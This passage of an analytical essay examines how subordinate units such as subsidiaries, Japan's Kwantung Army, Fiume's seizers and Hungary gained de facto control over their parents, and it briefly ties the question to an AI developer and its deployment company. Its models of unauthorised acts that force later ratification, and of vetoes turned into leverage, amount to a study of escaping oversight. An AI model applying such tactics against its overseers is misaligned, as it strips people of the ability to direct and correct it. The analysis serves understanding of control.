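In an earlier article, Mudambi and Navarra (2004) examined what managers do with such power. They connected it with rent-seeking, in which managers use their bargaining position to get more for their own unit at the expense of the company as a whole. They also argued that subsidiaries have a motive to share knowledge, because sharing can strengthen their position in the group. In Aghion and Tirole's model the unit often gains by keeping information from its parent, but a subsidiary may instead gain by supplying know-how that its sister companies come to rely on, as long as they can't learn to do without it.

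Bouquet and Birkinshaw (2008) distinguished a subsidiary's "weight", which comes from its place in the group, from its "voice", its managers' efforts to be noticed. A subsidiary in a small market has little weight, but its managers can still propose new ventures and build a reputation at headquarters. These efforts directly gain them attention, though headquarters may still refuse their proposals.

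Dörrenbacher and Gammelgaard examined how much such efforts achieve in the French subsidiaries of six German multinationals. They looked at initiatives, meaning ventures that a subsidiary starts for itself, often beyond its existing mandate, such as entering a new market or adopting a new technology. Local managers promoted them by lobbying and by presenting them in terms that headquarters already cared about. Relatively powerful subsidiaries needed little of this to win approval. Weak subsidiaries couldn't succeed without it, but often it wasn't enough. (Headquarters also turn down some valuable initiatives out of caution or fear of the unknown.)

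Persuasion therefore seems to work best for subsidiaries that headquarters already has reason to listen to. Six cases are too few to show how common this is. Winning approval also falls short of controlling the parent, because an approved initiative mostly enlarges the subsidiary's own business. Approval would matter more if each success made the parent more dependent on the subsidiary and the next proposal harder to refuse.

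A parent can come to depend on its subsidiary over time, as Pereira and colleagues (2016) described in one case. The parent can cause this itself by closing its own department once the subsidiary does the work. The people who could have taken the work back then leave, and a subsidiary that was easy to replace at first becomes hard to replace a few years later.

A strong position can also disappear quickly. Conroy, Collings and Clancy, in *Sowing the seeds of subsidiary influence*, argue that a mandate or resource may give a subsidiary a prominent role but won't guarantee lasting influence. A new chief executive, an acquisition or a change in what customers want can make an essential subsidiary much less important. In their account, corporate executives keep overall power, and subsidiary managers have to keep working on their relationships with those executives.

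### From a larger budget to control of the whole

For the most part, these findings do not show that a unit controls its parent. Hickson and colleagues set out to explain why some departments have more power than others, and the most powerful department in a brewery may still do whatever the owner tells it. At Illinois, a physics department with large grants might get more money than a classics department without having any say in whether the university opens a new campus.

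*The Effects of Departmental and Positional Power on Job Evaluation Outcomes*, a later paper, has much the same limit. It examines a different outcome, whether power helps departments succeed in job evaluations, but this is still about what a department gets for itself.

Lucas's measure of influence is more relevant here because it covers new products, pricing, marketing strategy and production planning as well as budgets, so every department was rated partly on matters outside its own remit. But he averaged the answers across these areas, so a production department could reach its score of 4.97 by dominating production planning while having little say over prices. He also didn't ask what happened when a department and the plant's management disagreed.

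The Illinois study doesn't show who won such disagreements either. It has no record of the budget that the university's leaders wanted beforehand, so a department's large share may mean that it overcame their resistance or that they valued its work all along.

Clegg's more basic objection, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, was that the 1971 theory neglected how power works in organisations, a charge critics had already made against theories of this type. One difficulty is that comparing departments leaves out the power of whoever decides which uncertainties count as critical. If a company's owners decide to leave a market, the department that understood that market loses its importance, however hard its people would have been to replace.

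The studies support one step in the argument for control, which is that units supplying something scarce and valuable tend to get more than other units. In the Illinois case, the advantage included money as well as reputation. A unit could use the same leverage to demand decisions outside its remit, as in the factory example, but none of these studies observed a unit doing so repeatedly.

### Dependence in both directions

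The parent usually has leverage too. It can cut a unit's budget, move its work elsewhere or close the unit, and it often owns the equipment, contracts and brand that the unit uses. AIG Financial Products could sell its swaps only because AIG guaranteed them. Similarly, a deployment company would need its developer's models and computing power.

In the bargaining example, the staff got 60 because they could earn 20 elsewhere. If their skills were useless outside the company, they would get 50. Their threat to leave also depends on all of them going together. Suppose the unit has 50 engineers and can keep working as long as 40 remain. The company can then let any one of them go, train a successor, and repeat until it has replaced them all. A unit can therefore be indispensable even though no single member is, and its power then depends on whether its members will act as a group.

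A unit can rarely leave its parent. A division is the parent's property and can't take its factory to a competitor. It can work slowly, withhold cooperation or lose its best people, but any of these may also damage its own prospects. By Emerson's reasoning, when two sides depend strongly on each other, each can still make the other do things it would rather not do.

Local allies can help a subsidiary, but they don't always protect it from closure. Dörrenbacher and Gammelgaard note that strong labour unions may press headquarters on a subsidiary's behalf, but that headquarters can undercut them by threatening to shut the plant. The threat is often enough if the subsidiary's managers believe it. They also cite a subsidiary whose managers argued so effectively against a closure that they delayed it by several years, though they used this influence only to keep their own plant open.

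In the Swedish town described in *Taking Charge*, some managers of local bank and insurance offices joined a regional network because they feared headquarters would move or cut back their operations. Others hoped to attract skilled work usually done in Stockholm. Offices often won such work at the expense of others in the same company, so headquarters could choose between them.

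## Acting first and leaving the parent to ratify

Headquarters can choose between its offices only before one of them commits to a plan. If an office signs a lease, hires staff and announces a new service before anyone in Stockholm hears of it, the managers there are left to decide whether to close the service, and they may keep one they would not have agreed to open.

### How a refusal turns into acceptance

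Suppose a frontier army could seize a province worth 5 to its government, but the burden of keeping it, in garrisons, administration and trouble with the neighbours, would be 7. If the general asks permission, the government compares 5 − 7 = −2 with the 0 it gets by doing nothing, and refuses.

Now suppose the general takes the province without asking. By the time the news reaches the capital, his troops hold it. Withdrawing them would leave the government with −4, because the opposition would call it a betrayal and the army might not obey. Keeping the province still gives the government −2, so it keeps it, though it would have preferred the 0 it would have had if the general had never taken it.

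Let *G* be the gain, *K* the cost of keeping it and *R* the cost of reversal. The general gets away with an act that the government would have forbidden whenever

$$0 < K - G < R$$

| Gain | Cost of keeping | Cost of reversal | Result if kept | Result if reversed | Would the parent have agreed? | What it does afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | +1 | −4 | Yes | Keeps |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | −2 | −4 | No | Keeps |
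| 5 | 7 | 1 | −2 | −1 | No | Reverses |
| 5 | 12 | 4 | −7 | −4 | No | Reverses |

A unit that wants to act without permission can therefore improve its chances of ratification by making its action harder for the parent to reverse or easier to keep. A parent company faces the same choice if a subsidiary has made commitments to clients that would be hard to break. But the method works only for things the unit can do by itself, so a frontier army can use it to start a war but not to pass a budget.

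The army may also have spent some of the 7 before the government hears anything. Suppose taking the province costs 3 and holding it costs 4. The government would refuse beforehand, because the total of 7 is more than the 5 the province is worth. Once the army has spent the 3, however, the government can have the province for a further 4, and would keep it even if withdrawal were free. That decision is sound because the remaining cost is less than the province's value. The government would be committing the sunk cost fallacy if it kept a province that cost another 6 to hold because soldiers had died taking it.

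Acceptance looks much worse if there will be more seizures. Suppose that reversing the first seizure would deter all later ones, while accepting it invites more, each of which leaves the government another 2 worse off. After accepting three seizures, the government has lost 6, when reversing the first would have limited the loss to 4. A government that expects this should reverse the first seizure. But the ministers in office would bear the loss themselves, in votes and abuse from the newspapers, while their successors would get most of the benefit. A threat to hand back whatever the army takes is therefore not very credible, because the general can also work out that the ministers lose less by accepting a seizure than by reversing it.

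### Anderson's two conditions

Governments have often faced this choice over territory. In *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, Anderson (2023) uses the term "inadvertent expansion" for cases where a state gains territory that people on its frontier planned to take and took without authorisation from the capital. He finds it most likely when leaders in the capital have weak control over their agents, which allows the act to happen, and little fear of the consequences of accepting it, which leads them to approve it afterwards.

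His later book, *Inadvertent Expansion*, explains why governments find it hard to refuse territory taken without orders. The resources for the conquest have already been spent, politicians and the public rally to their countrymen, and withdrawal would look like a humiliation. Rulers can also make withdrawal harder by what they say, as Czar Nicholas I did when he learned that an explorer had annexed the Amur basin for him without orders and declared, "Where once the Russian flag has been raised, never shall it be lowered."

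The agents know about these pressures and add to them. When Cecil Rhodes set out to take what became Rhodesia in 1890, he recruited young men from influential families so that the British government would find it harder to abandon them if they got into trouble.

Accepting a conquest also carries risks, and Anderson lists economic isolation, war with a regional power, and a crisis with another great power. Leaders sometimes run such risks in wars they have planned, where they choose the time and place and prepare for the consequences. They are less willing to run them for a conquest that somebody else chose.

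Governments also refuse for the simpler reason that *G* is small. Britain gave up the Transkei region of southern Africa in 1835, partly because it seemed worthless, and President Cleveland had no interest in Hawaii when American officials helped to deliver it in 1893.

### Evidence from 258 expansions

Anderson compiled 258 cases from 1816 to 2014 in which a great power used coercion to enter foreign territory, intending to stay. He found enough evidence to judge who ordered the move in 251 cases, 55 of which began without authorisation from the capital. His article puts the share at nearly 25 percent, though 55 out of 251 is 22 percent. Britain accounts for 20 of the cases and France for 19.

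For much of the nineteenth century, a government could hardly stop its distant agents in time. In 1850, St Petersburg had to wait at least five months for a reply to a message sent to the Amur. Michael Hicks Beach, the British colonial secretary, wrote of one official in 1878, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph". The official conquered Zululand without authorisation the following year.

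The figures fit his complaint. Where the territory had a telegraph station, 10 of 131 expansions (8 percent) were inadvertent, compared with 45 of 120 (38 percent) where it had none. The share was also lower among expansions likely to cause trouble with another great power or a strong regional state, at 9 percent compared with 32 percent for the others.

Telegraph lines spread over time and reached nearby places first, so the first comparison might reflect the date or the distance. Anderson therefore ran a regression that controlled for both, as well as for wider wars, the form of expansion and several features of the great power. A telegraph station was still associated with a 23-percentage-point lower probability of inadvertence (standard error about 7 points), and risk with a 14-point lower probability (standard error about 5.5 points). The result for risk is more fragile, because it loses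 statistical significance once he controls for sub-Saharan Africa, where 24 of the 55 cases occurred.

An agent who can be reached by telegraph can still disobey. He writes most of the reports that officials in the capital read, and he can ignore their replies. Thomas Robert Bugeaud, who fought for France in Algeria, thought an officer should burn his instructions "so as to avoid the temptation of reading them".

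Almost all these figures come from acquisitions that went through. Anderson left out failed attempts because a capital that quietly disowns an officer leaves few records of it. The 22 percent is therefore the share of successful expansions that began without orders, not the chance that a capital will accept an unauthorised one. That chance can't be calculated from the data because the number of refusals is unknown. Capitals would have accepted 73 percent of unauthorised expansions if they refused another 20, but only 22 percent if they refused another 200.

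The same gap makes the finding about risk hard to interpret. Agents may rarely attempt dangerous seizures, or they may attempt many and have the government return the territory. Anderson thinks unauthorised attempts probably fail more often than planned ones, in which case they would make up more than 22 percent of all attempts. He also cites data by Dan Altman and Melissa Lee, which cover attempts as well as successes. These data suggest that the military may have acted without orders from its civilian superiors in about one in five attempted conquests since 1950.

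Anderson compares pairs of cases to study why capitals accept or refuse territory their agents have claimed. French agents twice claimed Tonkin, in northern Vietnam, without orders from Paris. France gave it back after the first attempt, in 1873–74, because it worried about Germany and Britain. It kept Tonkin after the second, in 1882–83, because it expected little trouble, but war with China followed. Another pair is Manchuria, which Japan kept, and the port of Fiume, which Italy gave up. Both capitals had modern communications, so slow messages can't explain either case.

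### The Kwantung Army's plot

Japan gained a foothold in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, by defeating Russia in 1905. It took over the lease of a small peninsula and 1,129 kilometres of railway, and the Kwantung Army guarded both. Anderson puts the army's strength shortly before the invasion at 10,400. Manchuria's ruler, the warlord Zhang Xueliang, had about 250,000 men.

Zhang owed his position to an earlier unauthorised act. In June 1928 Kōmoto Daisaku, a colonel on the Kwantung Army's staff, had a train bombed, killing Zhang's father, Zhang Zuolin, a foreign ruler who had been an ally of Japan. The prime minister, Tanaka Giichi, told the emperor that he would punish those responsible. The army resisted, nobody faced a court martial, and Tanaka resigned the next year. Kōmoto received a light penalty, removal from the active list.

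The killing failed as strategy because it pushed the son towards the Chinese government in Nanjing. But it had shown other officers that Tokyo might do little to punish them.

Two of those officers were Ishiwara Kanji and his old classmate Itagaki Seishiro, who joined him on the Kwantung Army's staff in June 1929. Ishiwara expected an apocalyptic war between Japan and the West, and he wanted Manchuria's resources for it. The two men began serious planning that July. They designed the invasion as a chain of operations, each setting off the next, so that it would be hard to stop. In the months before the invasion, they and their allies sent pamphlets and speakers around Japan to build support. Ishiwara wrote in May 1931 that the army could, if necessary, create an occasion for the invasion and "force the nation to go along".

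The plotters couldn't keep their plan secret. On 11 September 1931 the emperor questioned the war minister, Minami Jiro, about discipline in the army. Four days later the consul general in Mukden telegraphed that the Kwantung Army was assembling troops and bringing out munitions. The War Ministry sent a major general, Tatekawa Yoshitsugu, to stop any plot. An accomplice at army headquarters in Tokyo cabled a warning that Tatekawa was coming, and the plotters brought the invasion forward from 27 September to the 18th, the day he was due. When Tatekawa arrived, Itagaki had him taken to a restaurant, where Tatekawa eventually passed out.

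At 10:20 that night, a charge laid by a Japanese lieutenant exploded on the railway just north of Mukden. It did little damage, and *Strategic Disharmony* (Lucas, 1995), a paper by an American air force colonel, gives the gap in the rail as 31 inches. The conspirators blamed Zhang's soldiers, and about 500 Japanese troops with artillery attacked a barracks holding around 10,000 of his men. Zhang had ordered his forces not to resist. The attackers took the barracks within a few hours and suffered 24 casualties. By three o'clock the next afternoon, the Kwantung Army held Mukden and Changchun, at the northern end of the railway.

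### How Tokyo came to accept Manchukuo

Prime Minister Wakatsuki Reijiro's cabinet met at eight o'clock on the morning after the explosion. It decided to contain the fighting and settle the dispute quickly, and Minami passed the order on that evening. On 23 September the cabinet also told the Kwantung Army to stay out of northern Manchuria.

Wakatsuki and his ministers mainly feared the reaction abroad. The Soviet Union had about 100,000 military personnel east of the Urals and had routed the Manchurian army two years earlier. Trade equalled about 35 percent of Japan's GDP, so sanctions would have badly hurt the economy. Wakatsuki warned his colleagues that if Japan set up a separate regime in Manchuria, "the whole world will be our enemy".

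In the earlier example's terms, ministers who thought like this might have put the loss from keeping Manchuria at 12 and the loss from withdrawing at 4. They had good reason to try to reverse the seizure.

Over the following months, the feared costs shrank. Zhang's armies mostly didn't fight. The Soviets offered a non-aggression pact in December, and the Western powers, preoccupied with the Depression, did little. Each week without a foreign response made the hawks look wiser and brought the feared cost down from 12 towards 7.

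Meanwhile, it became more dangerous for leaders in Tokyo to order a withdrawal. The press and public strongly supported the invasion. In October the authorities uncovered an officers' plot to overthrow the government and murder Wakatsuki and his foreign minister, Shidehara Kijuro. Rumours reached Tokyo that the Kwantung Army might secede from the empire, and army leaders there took them seriously enough to investigate. The army could also bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister.

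The cabinet gave way gradually. On 21 September the Japanese commander in Korea sent troops into Manchuria without the imperial order he needed, and the next day the cabinet agreed to pay for them. That month Japanese agents stirred up unrest in Kirin, a city east of Changchun, and the Kwantung Army then occupied the city on the pretext of protecting Japanese residents. It tried to do the same at Harbin, but the cabinet held firm for the time being. In November the army took Tsitsihar, in the north, despite the September order. Wakatsuki had already told an official of the imperial court, "I don't know what to do about the matter."

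Wakatsuki's cabinet fell on 12 December. The new prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, favoured a harder policy in Manchuria, although he too wanted to restore discipline, and the emperor had told him to. The army reached the Great Wall in early January and occupied Harbin on 5 February 1932. Wakatsuki's party lost 127 seats in the February election.

On 1 March the Kwantung Army's new state of Manchukuo declared independence. It was nominally a republic, but the army controlled it. Inukai put off recognising it because he feared the other powers, and Japan recognised it only in September, after his death. In the conquest, 2,530 Japanese soldiers had died. The Kwantung Army's job had been to defend a railway and about 3,700 square kilometres, and it now dominated a region more than 260 times as large.

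Some of the diplomatic consequences that ministers had warned of did follow, but too late to help them. The League of Nations sent a commission under Lord Lytton, which concluded that the army's operations "could not be regarded as acts of legitimate self-defense". Japan left the League in 1933. According to Asada (2017), the Kwantung Army took control of the rest of Manchuria between 1932 and 1935, and a railway there became a source of conflict with the Soviet Union.

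### How each unpunished act encouraged the next

An officer who is thinking of disobeying weighs the gain against the risk of punishment. Suppose he values the conquest at 10 and a court martial at −30. If he thinks he has an even chance of facing one, the expected loss is 15 and he obeys. If he sees a colleague go free and lowers his estimate to one in five, the expected loss is 6 and he goes ahead, even though the official penalty is the same.

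The officers went unpunished after Mukden, and their careers advanced. Ishiwara received a decoration and became a full colonel ahead of most of his classmates. Itagaki later became a general and war minister.

In late September 1931, one of the emperor's close advisers said that the plot's success in Manchuria would give some in the army the confidence to try the same thing in Japan. Within a month the authorities faced the October coup plot, although officers had also attempted a coup in March, before the Mukden incident.

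In February 1932 Inukai wrote to a senior army officer that he feared officers would get used to acting together in the belief that their "superiors would finally give ex post facto approval to all matters". He asked the army's elders to act before the habit spread. In May young officers stormed his residence and killed him.

This is good evidence of what leaders in Tokyo feared, but weaker evidence of what motivated the plotters. Ishiwara believed that Japan's survival depended on Manchuria, and he might have gone ahead even if Kōmoto had gone to prison. Leniency seems more likely to have mattered to the many officers whose cooperation he needed and who didn't share his prophecies.

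### Did the army in Tokyo really object?

The case for calling this control is weaker if Tokyo secretly wanted what the Kwantung Army did, and some people there certainly wanted it. Lucas reports that the operations division of the General Staff had approved the Kwantung Army's detailed plans for seizing Manchuria after any "incident". Two artillery pieces used against the Mukden barracks had arrived from Japan the week before. Some General Staff officers supported the speaking tours. Even Tatekawa may have been less of an obstacle than he seemed, since the accomplice's cable advised the plotters to strike early "to avoid implicating him".

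A general staff approves many plans that it may never use, so its approval didn't amount to an order to invade. The approval may have meant even less here, because Japanese field armies customarily had great freedom in operational planning. The guns are stronger evidence of the general staff's involvement.

Whether the Kwantung Army had de facto control depends on who counts as the parent. The cabinet and the emperor had said in advance what they wanted and repeated it after the explosion, but they then gave way several times on a question of foreign policy far outside the army's job of guarding a railway. By the test used earlier for AIG, the army had de facto control over the civilian government's policy in Manchuria during those months. Britain and the United States realised within days that Tokyo had lost control.

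If the parent is the army's own leadership, the colonels in Manchuria had much less disagreement to overcome. Minami was more hawkish than his colleagues, though he did care about discipline. The colonels' force of 10,400 also needed supplies and reinforcements, which a united high command could have withheld. So they probably needed their sympathisers at home, who made it too hard for everyone else to undo what the colonels had done.

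### Fiume, which Italy gave back

Italy had wanted Fiume, now Rijeka in Croatia, since the end of the First World War. American, British, French and Italian troops were occupying the city while the victors argued over it. In September 1919 the nationalist poet Gabriele D'Annunzio set out with 186 members of the Italian armed forces to take the city. Soldiers ordered to stop him cheered and joined him, and he arrived with at least 2,000 men. Nobody died. That evening he proclaimed that Fiume was part of Italy.

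Prime Minister Francesco Nitti faced many of the same pressures as Wakatsuki. The press treated D'Annunzio as a hero, troops kept deserting to him, and Nitti heard rumours of assassins. Nitti ordered a blockade, then softened it within days because he feared a popular backlash. But he never accepted the annexation. His successor, Giovanni Giolitti, signed a treaty in November 1920 that made Fiume an independent state, and at Christmas he sent in the army and navy. D'Annunzio left after a few dozen casualties and two naval shells aimed at his palace.

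Anderson attributes the difference mainly to geopolitical risk. Italy owed its wartime allies the equivalent of $3.5 billion and still depended on American credit, and President Wilson refused to let Italy have the city. Wakatsuki's fears of how other countries would react faded over the months, but Nitti's creditors kept repeating their demand.

That explanation is convincing, but the two cases also differed in other ways. When the king called a council of leading politicians and military chiefs two weeks after the seizure, all of them opposed D'Annunzio, whereas the Kwantung Army had friends in the high command. The Italian election of November 1919 also made refusal easier, because voters confirmed Nitti in office and gave the nationalists only a handful of seats. With only two cases and several differences between them, it is hard to say how much each difference contributed.

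Italy still took fifteen months to refuse, and it didn't punish D'Annunzio, because he was too popular. The journalist Benito Mussolini had followed his adventure closely and visited Fiume several times. Mussolini marched on Rome less than two years after D'Annunzio left the city.

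## Guaranteed seats and vetoes in the parent's institutions

A unit with guaranteed seats in its parent's institutions votes on the parent's decisions, so it has less need to break the law to force one than D'Annunzio had in his dealings with Rome.

Guaranteed seats help a unit most when the parent has no say over the unit's own affairs. Suppose a federation lets one province run its own schools, courts and taxes, but the province keeps a third of the seats in the federal parliament. The province's members can vote on schools in the rest of the federation, even though the other members can't vote on the province's schools. Since their own voters will never have to obey the laws that result, the province's members lose little by trading their votes on those laws for something they want.

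A parent company usually has votes in its subsidiary but gives the subsidiary none in its own decisions. OpenAI, for example, holds super-voting shares in its deployment company, which give it a larger share of the votes than of the capital.

### How 2 votes can equal 49

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies* (Leech, 2010) gives the example of three voters with 49, 49 and 2 percent of the votes, where a proposal needs 51 percent to pass. No voter can pass a proposal alone, but any two can, so the voter with 2 percent has as much power as either of the others.

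The Shapley-Shubik index expresses this as a number. If members join a coalition one at a time, one member's votes bring the total up to the quota. A member's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which its votes do this. Three members can join in six orders, and in every one the second to join brings the total to at least 51. Each member comes second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of one third.

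If the quota rises to 52, the small member can no longer complete a majority, because it and a large member have only 51 votes between them. Its index falls to zero, and each large member has an index of one half. A unit negotiating for seats should therefore care about the quota as well as the number of seats.

Even with a quota of 51, the small member can decide a vote only when the large ones disagree. If they vote the same way 90 times out of 100, it can decide at most the other ten. The index does not account for such patterns, because it treats every order as equally likely.

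A large minority stake can come close to control if everyone else's votes are scattered. Leech examined Conder Group, a London-listed company whose largest shareholder had 35 percent of the votes and the next largest 12.5 percent. The largest had 92 percent of the voting power and the next largest 0.3 percent on the Penrose-Banzhaf index, which is based on how often a member could change the result if everyone else voted at random. The Shapley-Shubik index gave them about 51 and 9 percent. Because these two standard indices differ so much, it would be unwise to base a claim of control on either one alone.

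### A united bloc among scattered voters

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, showed in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946) how much influence a small group can gain by voting together when nobody else does. Suppose 200 people always vote the same way and 10,000 others each toss a coin. The bloc has less than 2 percent of the 10,200 votes and needs 4,901 of the others to agree with it for a majority. On average 5,000 of them will, with a standard deviation of 50 (half the square root of 10,000). The bloc loses only if its support among the others falls about two standard deviations or more below the average, so it wins about 98 percent of the time.

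For a bloc of *B* people facing *n* others, the chance of winning is roughly

$$\Phi\left(\frac{B}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bloc has to grow only with the square root of the electorate, so 2,000 people could do equally well against a million.

This result depends on the strong assumptions that the bloc never splits, everybody votes, there are two options, and the other voters decide independently and are equally likely to choose either side. The table shows results under different assumptions about the other voters.

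| What the 10,000 other voters do | Bloc's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| All choose at random | 98% |
| 100 unite against the bloc and the rest choose at random | 84% |
| 200 unite against the bloc and the rest choose at random | 50% |
| All form blocs of 200, and each bloc chooses at random | 56% |
| Each has a 52% chance of opposing the bloc | 2% |

A two-point lean in opinion is enough to turn near-certain victory into near-certain defeat, and real electorates do lean. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the random-voting assumption on American and European elections and rejected it because it predicts more close results in large electorates than actually occur. This objection may be weaker in a small council where nobody knows how the members will vote. But council members also belong to parties, and a bloc of 2 percent can do little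 against a settled majority.

Opponents can also organise. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers a committee of nine people who vote at random. With no blocs, each member has a 27 percent chance of casting the deciding vote. If three of them agree to vote the way most of them prefer, the chance rises to 39 percent for those three and falls to 16 percent for everyone else. The other six then have a reason to form two blocs of three. If they do, all nine have a 25 percent chance, slightly less than they started with. Gelman thinks this may help explain why coalitions keep forming and breaking up.

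A subunit has an advantage because its representatives share an employer or a province, which gives them a reason to cooperate that the other members may lack. This advantage ends once the other members see what they are losing.

### Hungary after 1867

Austria's defeat by Prussia in 1866 left Emperor Franz Joseph deep in debt and in need of support at home, so he came to terms with Hungary, which he had put under military rule after the revolution of 1848–49. The Compromise of 1867 restored Hungary's parliament, government and courts. Franz Joseph had suspended the Austrian parliament in 1865, and it had little choice but to accept the finished agreement.

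From then on, Austria and Hungary shared a foreign minister, a war minister, and a finance minister who handled only the money for foreign affairs and war. Under Hungarian law, Hungary was an equal partner, not a subordinate unit. But the monarchy acted as one state under one ruler in foreign policy and war, so it is the parent in this case.

The Austrian and Hungarian parliaments each sent a delegation of 60 members to oversee the shared business. The delegations met separately, and voted together only if they couldn't agree. In a joint vote, a united Hungarian delegation needed just one Austrian vote to win. If each Austrian had a 90 percent chance of opposing Hungary, independently of the others, the chance that all 60 would oppose it was 0.2 percent. Hungary's greater unity was an advantage because the Austrian delegation's Germans, Czechs and Poles often disagreed.

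Hungary had half the delegates and, in 1869, about 43 percent of the monarchy's people, but at first it paid only 30 percent of the common costs that customs revenue didn't cover. Per head, Hungarians paid a little over half as much as Austrians. But Hungary was the poorer half, so its low share doesn't prove that it had more power. The share rose to 36.4 percent under the settlement of 1907, when Hungary had about 42 percent of the people. *The Rothschild Consortium and the State Debt* explains that Hungary also paid part of the interest on the old state debt, although it never acknowledged the principal as its own.

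The financial terms came up for renewal every ten years. Hungary repeatedly threatened to leave the common currency and won more than proportional control of the central bank, along with a policy that suited it very well. The threat worked because Hungary could have obtained quite good terms on its own, much as the engineers in the earlier bargaining example got more because they could earn 20 elsewhere. But both governments borrowed heavily, and the economic historian Flandreau finds that capital market discipline increased the central bank's own power.

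Renewals could disrupt Austrian politics too. In 1897 the Austrian prime minister, Count Badeni, needed Czech votes for the renewal and tried to win them by requiring officials in Bohemia to know Czech as well as German. German deputies brought parliament to a standstill, crowds rioted, and Badeni lost office.

### Dominance or mutual blocking

Historians disagree about whether Hungary dominated the monarchy or whether each half mostly blocked the other. Those who see dominance can point to 1870, when the common foreign minister, Count Beust, wanted to support France against Prussia. Hungary's prime minister, Gyula Andrássy, opposed him, and the monarchy stayed neutral. The next year Franz Joseph planned to give Bohemia more self-government, a matter for the Austrian half alone, but he dropped the plan after Andrássy objected.

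The Bohemian case looks like de facto control, because the emperor gave way on a matter outside Hungary's remit. But Andrássy had help in both cases. Prussia's quick victories soon made joining the war unattractive, and Austria's German liberals fought the Bohemian plan at least as hard as he did.

The disputes over the army are better described as mutual blocking. German was the language of command, but Hungarian nationalists wanted Hungarian for the regiments raised in Hungary. Both parliaments had to approve the number of recruits, so the Hungarian parliament could refuse an increase. The yearly intake stayed at about 103,000 from 1889 to 1912, while the population grew by roughly a fifth.

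Franz Joseph made some concessions, such as changing the army's title in 1889 from "imperial-royal" to "imperial and royal", because Hungarians wanted the extra word to mark their kingdom as separate. But he would not give up German commands, even though Hungary could keep the army small. When a nationalist coalition won the Hungarian election of 1905, he appointed a general as prime minister, and the new government threatened to give the vote to the mass of the population, which would have endangered the nationalists' hold on parliament. In February 1906 soldiers closed the parliament. The coalition took office that April, after dropping its demand for commands in Hungarian.

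Many Hungarians thought they were the ones being controlled. Lajos Kossuth, who had led the revolution, wrote of the Compromise, "I see in this act the death of the nation". The emperor commanded the army, could veto Hungarian laws, and had to approve the government's bills before parliament saw them.

Hungary seems to have had a strong veto over the monarchy's decisions and to have steered its monetary policy to some extent. But its defeat in the dispute over the army makes it hard to say that Hungary controlled the monarchy as a whole.

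### The Japanese army's seat in the cabinet

Japan's army had a more one-sided arrangement than Hungary's. According to Lucas, the government put the General Staff directly under the emperor in 1878, so civilian ministers could not command the army. But the army had a minister in the cabinet. A rule of 1900 (Lucas dates it to 1898) required him to be a serving general and the navy's minister to be a serving admiral.

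When a finance minister resigned, the prime minister could appoint any willing politician in his place, but a new army minister had to be a serving general. The army's leaders could make sure that no general accepted the post, and there could be no cabinet without an army minister.

The army used this power in 1912, when Prime Minister Saionji Kinmochi refused to pay for two new divisions. The army minister, Uehara Yūsaku, resigned in December, his superiors wouldn't supply a successor, and the cabinet fell. Angry crowds helped drive out the next prime minister, General Katsura Tarō, after two months. His successor, Admiral Yamamoto Gonnohyōe, made retired and reserve generals eligible to be army minister in 1913. The army didn't get its divisions until 1915, from a later cabinet.

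No retired or reserve general ever took the post under the relaxed rule. The services could still block a cabinet by persuasion and loyalty. In 1914, Kiyoura Keigo failed to form a cabinet because he couldn't get a navy minister.

In February 1936 young officers murdered several leading statesmen in a failed coup that left politicians afraid of another. General Terauchi Hisaichi, whom the army had chosen as its minister in Hirota Kōki's new cabinet, objected to several of Hirota's choices for other posts, including the diplomat Yoshida Shigeru as foreign minister. Hirota dropped them. In May his government restored the serving-officer rule, arguing that it would keep out retired generals who had sympathised with the rebels.

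Hirota's cabinet fell in early 1937, after Terauchi quarrelled with a member of parliament and demanded an election. The emperor then asked Ugaki Kazushige, a retired general who had cut four divisions in the 1920s, to form a government. The army refused to give him a minister, so he had to give up. Ishiwara Kanji, who had helped plan the seizure of Manchuria, was one of the leaders of this resistance. General Hayashi Senjūrō, who had sent troops from Korea into Manchuria without orders in 1931, became prime minister instead.

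The army brought down another cabinet in 1940. Admiral Yonai Mitsumasa, the prime minister, opposed an alliance with Germany. In July the army minister, Hata Shunroku, resigned, the army refused to replace him, and Yonai's government fell. In September the next cabinet, under Konoe Fumimaro, signed a pact with Germany and Italy.

This looks like the army steering foreign policy. Army officers would have said this was within their remit because, as Lucas explains, they defined "politics" as conflict between regional or private interests and thought they could override the parties on national defence. It is also unclear how much the army's veto changed. The resignation removed an obstacle, but the army did not choose the new policy alone. Germany had just defeated France, and many Japanese civilians, including Konoe's foreign minister, wanted the alliance too.

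### From blocking to steering

A single veto usually leaves things as they were, as it did in 1912. A unit that can veto repeatedly may come closer to choosing the outcome. Suppose the emperor's advisers have five candidates for prime minister. If the army can reject only one, it will reject the one it likes least. If it can reject as many as it wants, it can continue until only its favourite is left, as long as the country must have a cabinet and the advisers can't find more candidates. After a few rejections, the advisers may stop suggesting anyone they expect the army to refuse.

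A unit can also use its veto over one decision to gain control of another. Suppose a government needs a province's votes to pass a budget that is worth 30 to the rest of the country and 5 to the province. The province will support the budget only if the government also builds a railway that costs the rest of the country 12 and is worth 10 to the province. If the government agrees, the rest of the country gets 30 − 12 = 18 and the province gets 5 + 10 = 15. Without a budget both get nothing, so the government builds a railway it would have rejected as a separate proposal.

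The province would lose 5 by carrying out its threat, so a government that expects a new demand every year might refuse once to find out whether the province is bluffing. The concession may also be modest. In July 1914 Hungary's prime minister, István Tisza, held up the monarchy's decision to attack Serbia for about a week. He then agreed to it, and his colleagues promised not to annex Serbian territory beyond small changes to the border.

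It is harder for a unit to steer its parent if another unit also has a veto. Japan's navy could bring down a cabinet by the same method as the army, so neither service could safely insist on a government that the other would refuse to join. When two such units want opposite things, they are likely to deadlock or compromise.

Franz Joseph could also hold out against a unit much longer than a Japanese prime minister could. He kept a government in office in Hungary for about ten months against the will of the Hungarian parliament, and the nationalists gave way. A Japanese prime minister who couldn't find an army minister had to resign.

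## Own money and a supply of leaders

Franz Joseph and the Japanese army both won their disputes by outlasting their opponents. A unit can hold out longer if it funds itself, and it may avoid disputes altogether if its former members come to run the parent.

### How income and recruits protect a unit

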